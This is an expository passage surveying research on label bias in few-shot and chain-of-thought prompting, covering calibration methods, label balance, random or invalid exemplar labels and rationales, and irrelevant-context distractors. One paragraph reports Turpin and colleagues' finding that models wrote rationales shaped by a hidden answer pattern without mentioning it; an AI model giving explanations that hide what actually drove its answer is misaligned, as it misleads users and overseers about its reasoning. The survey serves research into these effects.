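- Majority-label bias is a pull towards the class that appears most often in the prompt. A one-shot prompt is the extreme case, because only one class appears. On DBPedia, which sorts texts into 14 topics, the model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no exemplar to 25.9% with one, and the researchers found that it often just repeated the exemplar's class.
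- Recency bias is a pull towards labels near the end of the prompt. When three positive exemplars came before one negative exemplar, the model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.
- Common-token bias is a pull towards words that are frequent in the text on which the model was trained. DBPedia has equally many items per topic, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The common-token bias doesn't depend on exemplars, so a model can lean towards one class even without them. The exemplars' labels may strengthen that lean or cancel it.

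Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases together usually shift all of the model's probabilities in one direction. With one sentiment prompt, the model gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, including many negative ones. But it still tended to give positive reviews higher probabilities than negative ones, so raising the threshold for answering "positive" from 50% to 68% would have made it right 94% of the time.

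### Contextual calibration

If the bias is a shift, a researcher can measure it and remove it. Zhao and colleagues did this by keeping the exemplars and replacing the test question with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability, so any departure from that is an estimate of the pull from the prompt and the model's training.

Let E be the exemplar set, x the question and x₀ the content-free input. The method, called contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for x₀ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

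q(y) = [p(y | E, x) / p(y | E, x₀)] / (the sum of this ratio over all labels)

Suppose the model gives a review probabilities of 0.6 for positive and 0.4 for negative, but gives "N/A" 0.7 and 0.3. The ratios are 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333. Rescaled, they become about 0.39 and 0.61, and the answer flips from positive to negative. The model had given this review a lower probability of being positive than it gave to no review at all. With two classes, the correction simply raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 70%. (Zhao and colleagues rescale with a softmax function, which picks the same label.)

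They tested the method on five random exemplar sets per task. These are the results with four exemplars:

| Task | GPT-3 size | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 2.7 billion weights | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 175 billion | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| News topic (AGNews) | 2.7 billion | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 71.1 ± 8.5 |
| News topic (AGNews) | 175 billion | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
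| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 2.7 billion | 44.0 ± 1.4 | 54.5 ± 4.7 |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 175 billion | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 60.4 ± 8.1 |

*Mean accuracy in percent over five exemplar sets, with the standard deviation.*

For the large model on news topics, most of the difference between exemplar sets disappeared. For the small model on the same task, accuracy rose by 28 points, but the spread between exemplar sets stayed the same. So a constant shift explains part of the sensitivity to exemplars, and in some cases almost none of it.

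Contextual calibration also works less well on newer models. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten open models on 279 classification tasks and found that it brought little or no gain. It made label bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Reif and Schwartz suspect this is because strings like "N/A" look nothing like the inputs in that training. Their alternative, leave-one-out calibration, removes each exemplar from the prompt in turn, asks the model to label it using the others, and uses the average probabilities in place of those for "N/A". With 8 or 16 exemplars, it beat the other calibration methods they tried on both accuracy and bias, though some bias remained.

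### How much does label balance matter?

Reif and Schwartz also ran the broadest test of label balance, using the 197 two-class tasks in their collection. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral models eight exemplars, with four to eight from the same class. Each task had two exemplar sets at each of these five levels, and at the unbalanced levels each class was the majority in one set. Accuracy and bias changed little until one class made up more than 75% of the exemplars, meaning seven or all eight.

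This is good news for someone who writes a slightly lopsided prompt, but a mild imbalance may still pull the model's answers. Reif and Schwartz averaged bias over both directions of imbalance, and one of the bias measures is the distance between a label's average probability and 50%. Suppose a model with balanced exemplars gives label A an average probability of 0.60, a bias of 0.10. Six exemplars of A and two of B might raise this to 0.65, and the reverse might lower it to 0.55. The biases are then 0.15 and 0.05, which still average 0.10. The average starts to rise only when the pull from the exemplars exceeds the model's original bias, so the flat curve could hide a pull that grows with every added exemplar.

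*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested this pull in three models that take images as well as text: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models judged whether a skin lesion was malignant and whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung, though Claude declined to answer so many X-ray questions that the researchers left it out of that task. With the number of exemplars fixed, the share of positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive exemplars. The exceptions were two data points on the X-ray task, both from prompts with only positive exemplars.

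The exemplar labels also pulled these models' answers differently for different groups of patients. When Xu and colleagues made positive labels more common among exemplars from one group than from another, most of the models' answers followed the same pattern. The gap between groups reached 30 percentage points for skin lesions, between patients with light and dark skin, and about 10 points for X-rays, between men and women. Contextual calibration applies the same correction to every question, so it couldn't remove a pull that differs between groups.

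Following the exemplars' labels can help a model. If a quarter of the exemplars show malignant lesions and a quarter of the patients have them, the labels give the model a good estimate of how common malignancy is. Xu and colleagues therefore advise users to match the exemplars' labels to the rates they expect, overall and within each group. When one class is rare, this advice conflicts with the common practice of showing equal numbers of exemplars from each class.

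The pull may be weaker in larger models. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open language models, repeats the four-exemplar sentiment test and finds a weaker link between the majority class and the model's answers in larger and instruction-tuned versions. Still, exemplars do not reliably remove label bias in strong models. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o classified students, based on their dialogues with an AI, as "sensing" learners, who prefer concrete facts, or "intuitive" learners, who prefer ideas. With labeled exemplars in the prompt, it recognized 112 of the 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones. Its accuracy was 73%, slightly below the 75% it would have reached by always answering "sensing." On another pair of learning styles, adding exemplars reversed the direction of its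 bias.

### A skewed judge

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their judge of video answers with four exemplars instead of one. Each exemplar ended in a verdict of "Yes" or "No", and the researchers compared sets skewed toward "Yes" with sets equally skewed toward "No". The judge's verdict was whichever word had the higher probability. The judge was given the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, in every condition, so only the exemplars could change its verdicts. Two people labeled the same answers, and another language model settled their disagreements.

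| Exemplars with "Yes" | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| Two of four | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| Two of four (another set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| Three of four | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

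With three "Yes" exemplars, the judge accepted 29.5 points more answers than the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 more on MSVD-QA. With three "No" exemplars, it stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus.

The total number of errors barely shows the problem, because the skewed labels changed which errors the judge made. On NExT-QA, it made 73 errors with three "Yes" exemplars and 82 with one of the balanced sets, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the skewed prompt to that balanced one.

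Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge leans towards accepting, so a "Yes" skew adds to the lean while a "No" skew first has to cancel it. Their table gives this little support, because with balanced exemplars the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the humans did. Perhaps the "Yes" skew had more effect because many of the rejected answers were close to the threshold and few of the accepted ones were. The researchers didn't record the probabilities that would settle this.

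The result also rests on a single exemplar set for each skew. The set with three "Yes" verdicts had a different mix of question types from the others. Each set also had one fixed order, so recency could have added to the effect of the majority label. Ahmad and colleagues reply that accuracy differs by only about nine points between question types, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30. They add that "Yes" exemplars also raised acceptance in their one-shot runs. In those runs, one "Yes" exemplar from a set with the usual mix beat both "No" exemplars on both benchmarks. But a single exemplar has only one question type, so these runs can't rule out question type as a confound.

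### Do the labels have to be correct?

A label can pull a model's answers even when it doesn't match the exemplar's text. Min, Lyu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) gave six models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 exemplars with labels replaced by random ones from the same task. Across 26 datasets, nearly all models lost between 0 and 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

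They then tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a small model trained specifically to learn from exemplars, kept 92% of the improvement that correctly labeled exemplars brought on classification tasks. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no exemplars.

Models that predict the label from the text, as in all the prompts described so far, scored 5 to 16 points lower when the exemplar labels were random English words than when they were random labels from the task. So these models were partly using the exemplars as a list of possible answers. When Min and colleagues drew the random labels in the dataset's true proportions instead of giving each class an equal chance, the loss from random labeling shrank further. This fits with the majority-label bias, in which how often each label appears matters more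 than which sentence it is paired with.

Later researchers have disputed how general Min and colleagues' results are. Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, describe follow-up work in which performance dropped significantly as the number of randomly labeled exemplars grew. Min and colleagues' results also come from models from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how current models respond to wrong labels.

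### Where labels can act when there is a rationale

With CoT prompting, the probability of an answer y is a sum over all the rationales r that the model might write:

p(y | E, x) = Σᵣ p(r | E, x) × p(y | E, x, r)

Because the exemplar set E appears in both factors, its labels can act through the rationale or at the final step.

Take the sentence "Clinicians might consider earlier screening in smokers" and the question of whether it gives advice. In a hypothetical model, suppose every rationale either finds advice or finds none, and that the answer nearly always follows: the probability of "yes" is 0.95 after a rationale that finds advice and 0.05 after one that doesn't. With balanced exemplars, 40% of the rationales find advice:

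p(yes) = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.41

If most of the exemplars have the label "yes", the model may look harder for signs of advice, as their rationales do. Say that 60% of its rationales now find some:

p(yes) = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59

The answer has changed from "no" to "yes", but the final step has not changed. The new rationale reads as a sensible argument that leads to the answer.

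Now suppose that the exemplars leave the rationales alone, but that many of the rationales don't settle the matter. Of the rationales, 20% find advice, 20% find none, and 60% only remark that the sentence is about screening and uses the word "might". After one of these undecided rationales, the model has to guess, and it says "yes" with a probability of 0.40 when the exemplars are balanced:

p(yes) = 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.44

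With mostly "yes" exemplars, the guess after an undecided rationale shifts to 0.70:

p(yes) = 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.62

This is the same bias that affects direct prompting, but it acts only when the rationale does not settle the answer. If only 5% of the rationales were undecided, the same shift from 0.40 to 0.70 would raise the overall probability by 1.5 percentage points instead of 18.

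A rationale for an arithmetic problem usually ends in a number, so the model has little left to guess. A rationale about tone, intent or the strength of a recommendation often ends without a clear verdict, so labels should influence those answers more. The coin-flip results are consistent with this, since all three annotators' prompts had the same labels but exemplar order mattered only with two annotators' rationales. The one-shot results on health advice are consistent with both routes, because the class and the rationale changed together.

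### Why calibration is harder with rationales

Contextual calibration uses the model's answer probabilities for a question with no content. Under direct prompting, getting them takes one query. Under CoT prompting, the model first writes a rationale about "N/A", and it might write that there is no sentence and so no advice. Its probabilities might then be 0.02 for "yes" and 0.98 for "no", which reflect a sound argument about an empty input. Dividing by them would badly distort the real answers. After renormalizing, a sentence with a "yes" probability of only 0.10 would come out at 0.84.

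A researcher could instead correct only the final step, after the model has written its rationale. That might work for rationales that don't favor either answer, but if the labels have influenced the rationale, correcting the final step won't remove that influence. Suppose the exemplars led the model to write that the sentence gives advice, and the final step then gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05. Dividing by 0.7 and 0.3, as in the sentiment example, and rescaling so the two sum to 1 still leaves "yes" at 0.89.

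To correct the whole sum, a researcher would have to estimate it by sampling many rationales for each question and counting the answers. With 100 samples, the standard error is up to five percentage points. Many commercial services don't provide even the final probabilities, so Xu and colleagues had to take their models' answers from the generated text.

Leave-one-out calibration looks easier to adapt to chain-of-thought prompting because it uses real questions, and a model can write a proper rationale for each. But eight exemplars give only eight rationales for estimating the bias, and Reif and Schwartz tested the method only on answers without reasoning.

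### Does the final answer follow the rationale?

Exemplar labels can affect the final step only if the rationale doesn't fully determine the answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by splitting CoT prompting into the same two stages. They used zero-shot CoT prompts, so the bias they studied comes from the model's prior beliefs, not exemplars. They measured those beliefs by the probabilities the model gives each option when it answers directly.

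In one experiment, Wan and colleagues had a model answer questions using rationales written by another model. They kept only the questions where the rationale contained enough information to answer and supported a different option from the one the answering model had preferred. The table shows how often the answering model followed the rationale, by how strongly it had preferred its original option.

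| Questions | Rationale by | Answer by | Strong belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

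When the model's belief was strong, it followed the rationale about half the time or less. Four larger models decided by majority vote which option each rationale supported, so some of the apparent mismatches between rationale and answer may be errors in that vote. But the model followed the rationale steadily more often as its belief weakened, which would be hard to explain by voting errors.

Beliefs affected the rationales too. When Mistral was confident in its direct answer to a CommonsenseQA question, its rationales were shorter, gave less space to rejecting the other options and more often supported the answer it already preferred. If a bias from exemplar labels works like one from training, it should affect both the rationale and the answer. Wan and colleagues' experiments can't confirm this because the prompts contained no exemplars.

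In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs that exemplars influence a model's answer without going through the rationale. They gave 16 models tasks in which a hidden rule turns inputs into outputs, such as a function on lists of numbers or a translation into an invented language. Across nine datasets, direct answers were on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate than answers given after a rationale, and in tests on two of the datasets the gap grew with the number of exemplars.

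Zheng and colleagues checked whether the models' rationales stated the right rule and applied it correctly. On MiniSCAN, one of the translation tasks, the models did both in only 5.3% of cases, but their CoT answers were correct in 16.7%. Many of the correct answers therefore followed a rationale that got the rule or its application wrong. The researchers conclude that the model also picks up the pattern directly from the exemplars, as it does without a rationale, and that this often produces the right answer when the rationale fails.

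They also had models recite Shakespeare sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer, which suggests that exemplars lose influence when more text separates them from the answer. If this holds for labels too, a long rationale might weaken their pull merely by its length, even when it contains no useful reasoning. This is a guess, because the tasks they tested did not have a small set of classes and the exemplars contained no rationales.

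### Random labels next to real rationales

Chochlakis and colleagues tested this more directly, using exemplars with both labels and rationales written by experts. One task was to identify which of seven groups of emotions a text expresses, and the other was to identify which of six moral concerns, such as care or loyalty, it touches on. Both tasks are subjective, and a text can have several labels. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in two sizes each, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, on 100 texts per task.

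CoT prompting improved results on the emotion task for the smallest model but did little for the better ones. The researchers then gave the exemplars random labels, random rationales, or both, and measured how similar the model's answers were to its answers with the intact prompt.

For the weaker models, random rationales changed the answers noticeably, while random labels had hardly any effect, about as little as switching to another expert's equally valid rationales. For the larger Llama 3 model and the GPT models, even randomizing both the rationales and the labels changed little, and the answers to the original prompt were closer to the answers to the randomized prompt than to the correct answers. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that the larger models have fixed ways of reasoning about emotion and morality, which the prompt triggers but doesn't change.

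Like Min and colleagues, the researchers tested whether labels have to be correct, so labels may still matter when there are rationales. They drew the random labels from the dataset itself, which made each label about as common in the scrambled prompts as in the intact ones. A pull towards the most frequent label would therefore have been equally strong in both versions.

One of their results does suggest that scrambled exemplars can disturb the final step from rationale to label. Two experts rated whether GPT-4o's labels could be derived from its own rationales. On the morality task, the share that could was 87% with the intact prompt and 48% when both labels and rationales were scrambled, although 81% of the rationales were still reasonable. The model may have copied the mismatch between rationale and label in the exemplars. The emotion task showed no such drop, with 92% for the intact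 prompt and 94% for the scrambled one.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues reordered the exemplars' multiple-choice options in some few-shot prompts so that the right answer was always "(A)". This strongly influenced the reasoning that models wrote for new questions, and the models systematically failed to mention the pattern. This is an example of the rationale route, in which the exemplars' answers change the argument, and the argument then looks like the reason for the answer. However, "(A)" is not a class, because it stands for something different in every question, and giving every exemplar the same letter is the most extreme imbalance possible.

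### The missing experiment

The studies of label balance by Zhao, by Reif and Schwartz, by Xu and by Ahmad all used exemplars without rationales. Chochlakis and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues in the first CoT experiments, used rationales but did not vary the label balance. So none of these studies varied the label balance of exemplars that had rationales.

A test that did so could also separate the two routes. A researcher would write one balanced exemplar set and one with mostly "yes" labels, let the model write its rationales with one set in the prompt, and then place each finished rationale behind the other set for the final answer:

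| Exemplars while the model writes its rationale | Exemplars while it gives its answer | What a change in the share of "yes" answers measures |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | Nothing: this is the baseline |
| Mostly "yes" | Balanced | The pull through the rationale |
| Balanced | Mostly "yes" | The pull at the final step |
| Mostly "yes" | Mostly "yes" | Both together |

Wan and colleagues have swapped rationales between models in this way, so the method is practical, at least for models that anyone can run. The researcher would need several exemplar sets for each label balance but not many questions. With 200 questions, the standard error of a share of answers is at most 3.5 percentage points, so a pull as large as the one on Ahmad and colleagues' judge would be easy to see.

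## Which parts of an exemplar does the model use?

A class label takes up only a word or two of a chain-of-thought exemplar. To find out what the other parts contribute, researchers run ablations, in which they damage one part, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how far accuracy falls. Most of these ablations date from 2022 and 2023, so their results mainly describe models of that period.

### Rationales with invalid reasoning

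In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether invalid reasoning in the exemplars makes a model reason badly. They took the eight math exemplars from Wei and colleagues' prompt and kept each question, its correct answer and the opening sentences that restate the facts, but changed the later steps so that they no longer led to the answer. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to get the sister's 10 extra chocolates, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the question, to reach the correct answer, 39.

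On 800 GSM8K problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 48.5% when the exemplars had valid rationales, 39.5% when they had invalid ones, and 15.4% with direct prompting. When it answered correctly after exemplars with invalid rationales, its own reasoning was almost always sound.

The researchers then shuffled the steps of the valid rationales, or replaced the numbers, the wording or both with material from other problems.

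| Exemplars | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale (direct prompting) | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid rationale | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Numbers and wording out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Unrelated numbers | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
| Unrelated wording | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
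| Unrelated numbers and wording | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

*Accuracy in percent on GSM8K.*

Wang and colleagues call the loss from invalid reasoning small because the model keeps over 80% of its accuracy. That figure includes the 15.4% the model scores without any rationale, to which valid rationales add 33 points and invalid ones add 24, or about 73% as much. The counts also suggest that the two prompts differ systematically, though the researchers doubt it. The model solved 196 problems with only one of the two prompts, 134 with the valid one and 62 with the invalid one. If the prompts were equally good, the expected split would be 98 each, with a standard deviation of seven.

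Still, the valid sets that Wei and colleagues compared on LaMDA differed by an even larger share of the gain from CoT prompting. Wang and colleagues wrote only one invalid set for math, so some of the nine points may come from its wording.

Rationales from a different problem did far more harm, and text-davinci-002 scored lower with them than with direct prompting. The researchers read 20 of the rationales it wrote in this condition and found that 15 had nothing to do with the question. Many were about cats and dogs or passengers and buses. In a sense the model had followed its exemplars, which also paired each question with reasoning about something else. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems, scored about the same with every kind of rationale.

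Critics objected that such results came from a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the test on the 23 tasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, three exemplars per task. Averaged over the tasks, invalid rationales scored slightly below valid ones and above direct prompting, though the ranking varied by task.

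These invalid rationales contained some correct reasoning. The one for true-or-false expressions correctly explains the order of operations, then claims that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the published prompts for at least three of the tasks already contained errors, such as the claim that −61 × −3 is 123. The people who wrote the prompts confirmed the mistakes, which nobody had noticed from the scores.

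### Numbers, equations and wording

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided exemplars into three components. Symbols are the things the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or athletes. Patterns are the structures that connect them, such as equations. Text is everything else. They changed one component at a time and tested PaLM 62B, a smaller version of Google's PaLM model, on math problems, sports plausibility, date calculations and sorting lists of numbers.

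| Change to the exemplars | GSM8K | Sports (yes/no) | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale (direct prompting) | 10.1 | 71.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| None (CoT) | 27.4 | 93.7 | 45.2 | 60.6 |
| Placeholders such as α for symbols | 25.7 | 92.1 | 37.4 | 61.8 |
| Unusual symbols, such as dates after 3000 | 28.2 | 79.7 | 44.5 | 80.0 |
| Patterns removed | 21.5 | 79.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| Only patterns left | 10.0 | 74.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
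| Wrong patterns, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| Odd word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2 | 68.3 | 30.8 | not tested |

*Accuracy in percent.*

Exact numbers mattered little on GSM8K, and false equations lowered accuracy by only three points. Equations without words were useless. Rationales without equations kept about two-thirds of the gain on GSM8K, so Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's conclusion that text and patterns work only together is a little too strong there. They also found, like Wang and colleagues, that a rationale has to match its question. When the question was about Shawn's toys and the rationale about Teddy's cookies, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 16.6%.

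The sports task is the exception. Its rationales name the athlete's sport and the sport the action belongs to, and the answer is "yes" if the two match. Putting a wrong sport into the rationales reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. False arithmetic probably does little harm because the model can already add. In the sports exemplars, however, only the rationale states the rule connecting the sentence to its label, so the model can learn the wrong rule from a wrong sport.

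On a sorting task, replacing the single-digit numbers in the exemplars with numbers above 10 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 80.0%, although the logic of the rationales was the same.

### Where wrong steps do harm

Later work found much larger losses from flawed rationales. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, inserted extra steps between the valid steps of each rationale and kept the exemplars' questions and answers correct. Some of the extra steps were irrelevant, such as following the digit 5 with the fact that the Earth has five oceans. Others were inaccurate, such as a stray sum like 5 + 9 = 14. Each GPT-3.5 prompt contained three exemplars.

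| Task | Clean rationales | With irrelevant steps | With inaccurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 13.1 |
| Addition in base 11 | 23.9 | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| Turning commands into action codes | 32.7 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| The same, with longer commands | 9.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Working out family relations | 45.7 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over three amounts of noise.*

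In base-9 arithmetic, accuracy fell by half, from 46.4% to 23.2%, when two of the ten reasoning steps in an exemplar were inaccurate, and to 6.0% when six of fourteen were. But when Wang and colleagues had earlier replaced nearly all the reasoning in GSM8K exemplars, accuracy fell by only nine percentage points.

The most likely reason is that the tasks differ in how much the model has to learn from the prompt. GPT-3.5's training data included a lot of ordinary arithmetic but little addition in base 9, so the model depended on the exemplars for the procedure. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) reports a similar result for a task where the exemplars are the only source of the rule. The model gets eight pairs of number lists and has to infer the function that turns the first list in each pair into the second. Corrupting a single pair substantially worsened its performance, and telling it that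 some examples might be wrong helped only partly.

### Irrelevant sentences in the test question

All of these experiments damaged the exemplars. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the exemplar intact and tested the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence to the test question. Chen and colleagues compared their one-shot results with this distraction effect.

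Shi and colleagues built a dataset called GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). They took 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training data and picked 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Just before each problem's final question they inserted one sentence from a template, and varied three things about it:

- the topic, which was either close to the problem's or unrelated, such as somebody's shoe size
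- the person, who was either connected to someone in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger
- the number, which was either similar in size to the problem's numbers or very different

The combinations gave 58,052 problems, all with the same answers as the originals. The experiments used a random sample of 4,000, about 40 versions of each original, and ran mostly on Codex.

"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" compared four prompting methods. Three of them used a single exemplar about Elsa's and Anna's apples: ordinary CoT, least-to-most prompting (the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order), and a prompt whose solution is a short Python program. The fourth was zero-shot CoT. Some prompts also told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". In another variant, the exemplar's question included the irrelevant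 sentence "Liz has 4 peaches", but its rationale stayed the same and did not mention Liz.

| Method | Original problems | With a distractor | Plus instruction | Distractor in exemplar too | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 82.8 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | no exemplar | no exemplar |

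*Accuracy in percent with Codex.*

With CoT prompting, adding one irrelevant sentence to a problem lowered accuracy by 23 points. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. In one published example, a bar of soap lasts Maria two months, and the added sentence says that her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. The model priced a year's soap at $96 instead of $48, as if Maria needed a new bar every month. It solved only 6 of the 100 original problems correctly with every version of the added sentence tested.

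Some of the drop probably comes from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. The same CoT prompt scored only 60.3% on a broader sample of GSM8K, so the 100 problems must include some that a method solved by luck, and almost any edit could have made it fail on those. But this selection can't explain the gap between on-topic and unrelated sentences, because both kinds were tested on the same 100 problems.

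### Exemplars that resemble the noisy question

Putting a distractor in the exemplar recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that CoT prompting lost to distractors, and the number of problems solved in every version rose from 6 to 14. On problems without distractors, scores stayed within two points of those with the clean exemplar. The written instruction helped CoT prompting about as much, so the model may mainly learn from the exemplar that some of the information is useless.

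More exemplars didn't reliably help. A prompt with four exemplars, none containing irrelevant information, beat the one-exemplar prompt by six points on ordinary GSM8K problems. On problems that needed more than two steps and had an irrelevant sentence added, it scored 69.4%, against 70.8% for the single exemplar. Adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information widened the gap, with scores of 70.6% and 76.0%. Shi and colleagues suggest that longer prompts lead to some overfitting, but the four exemplars also contained different problems, so their number may not be the cause.

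Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, found a similar benefit for other kinds of noise. They introduced typos, replaced words with synonyms, repeated a sentence, or stated the result of the first reasoning step. When only the test question was noisy, synonyms did the most harm, lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 to 12 points. They then added the same kind of noise to up to all eight exemplars in the prompt. Making all eight noisy instead of none raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K by 3.5 points on average, with gains between 1.1 and 11.4 points. Typos were the exception, perhaps because the model's training data contained so many.

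*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict this. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. For a dataset called GSM-NoOp, it added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

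With eight ordinary exemplars, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7% accuracy on the templated problems to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried two kinds of exemplars that should have helped. In one prompt, all eight were versions of the test problem with other numbers and no distracting clause. In the other, they were different GSM-NoOp problems, each solved by ignoring its distracting clause. Neither kind restored the accuracy of the models the researchers highlight. With the second kind, Llama 3 8B scored the same as before and Phi-3 slightly worse. However, some models that were weaker on ordinary problems did much better with versions of the test problem.

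The disagreement with Shi and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues judge the first kind of exemplar by whether scores stay within a standard deviation, which for these models was about four points, close to the 4.4-point gain that Shi and colleagues measured with CoT prompting. In both studies, a matching exemplar did not undo most of the damage.

A few of the GSM-NoOp clauses are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the calculation, which counted as an error, but a person might read the question the same way.

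### Can an exemplar itself be irrelevant context?

In GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp, the distractor is in the test question, and the model has to decide whether to use it. An exemplar is a separate, solved case that comes before the question, and the model is supposed to imitate it without using its facts. A model that adds Liz's peaches to the total makes a different mistake from one that answers "strong advice" because its exemplar did. So these datasets provide only indirect evidence about badly chosen exemplars, and Chen and colleagues' comparison is an analogy.

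An exemplar can distract a model by resembling the question too closely. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that treat an exemplar and a question with similar wording as the same problem and copy steps or even the conclusion. In its main illustration, the exemplar uses the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible, and splits the digits into groups that sum to about 18. The test question uses the same digits but asks about divisibility by 22. The model copies the 18 and uses it as the sum of the digits in odd positions and of those in even positions. That value is correct if each digit appears exactly once, but the model skipped the argument for it.

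Text on a related subject can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured how a sentence placed before a prompt changes the score that Llama 3.1 8B gives to the correct next word. Unrelated sentences and random words lowered the score slightly. But before the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", a sentence about Russian in Russia moved the model from answers such as "love" and "football" towards "Spanish". The sentence contains no information about Argentina, but it shows that the answer should be a language. An exemplar can likewise show the model what kind of answer is wanted.

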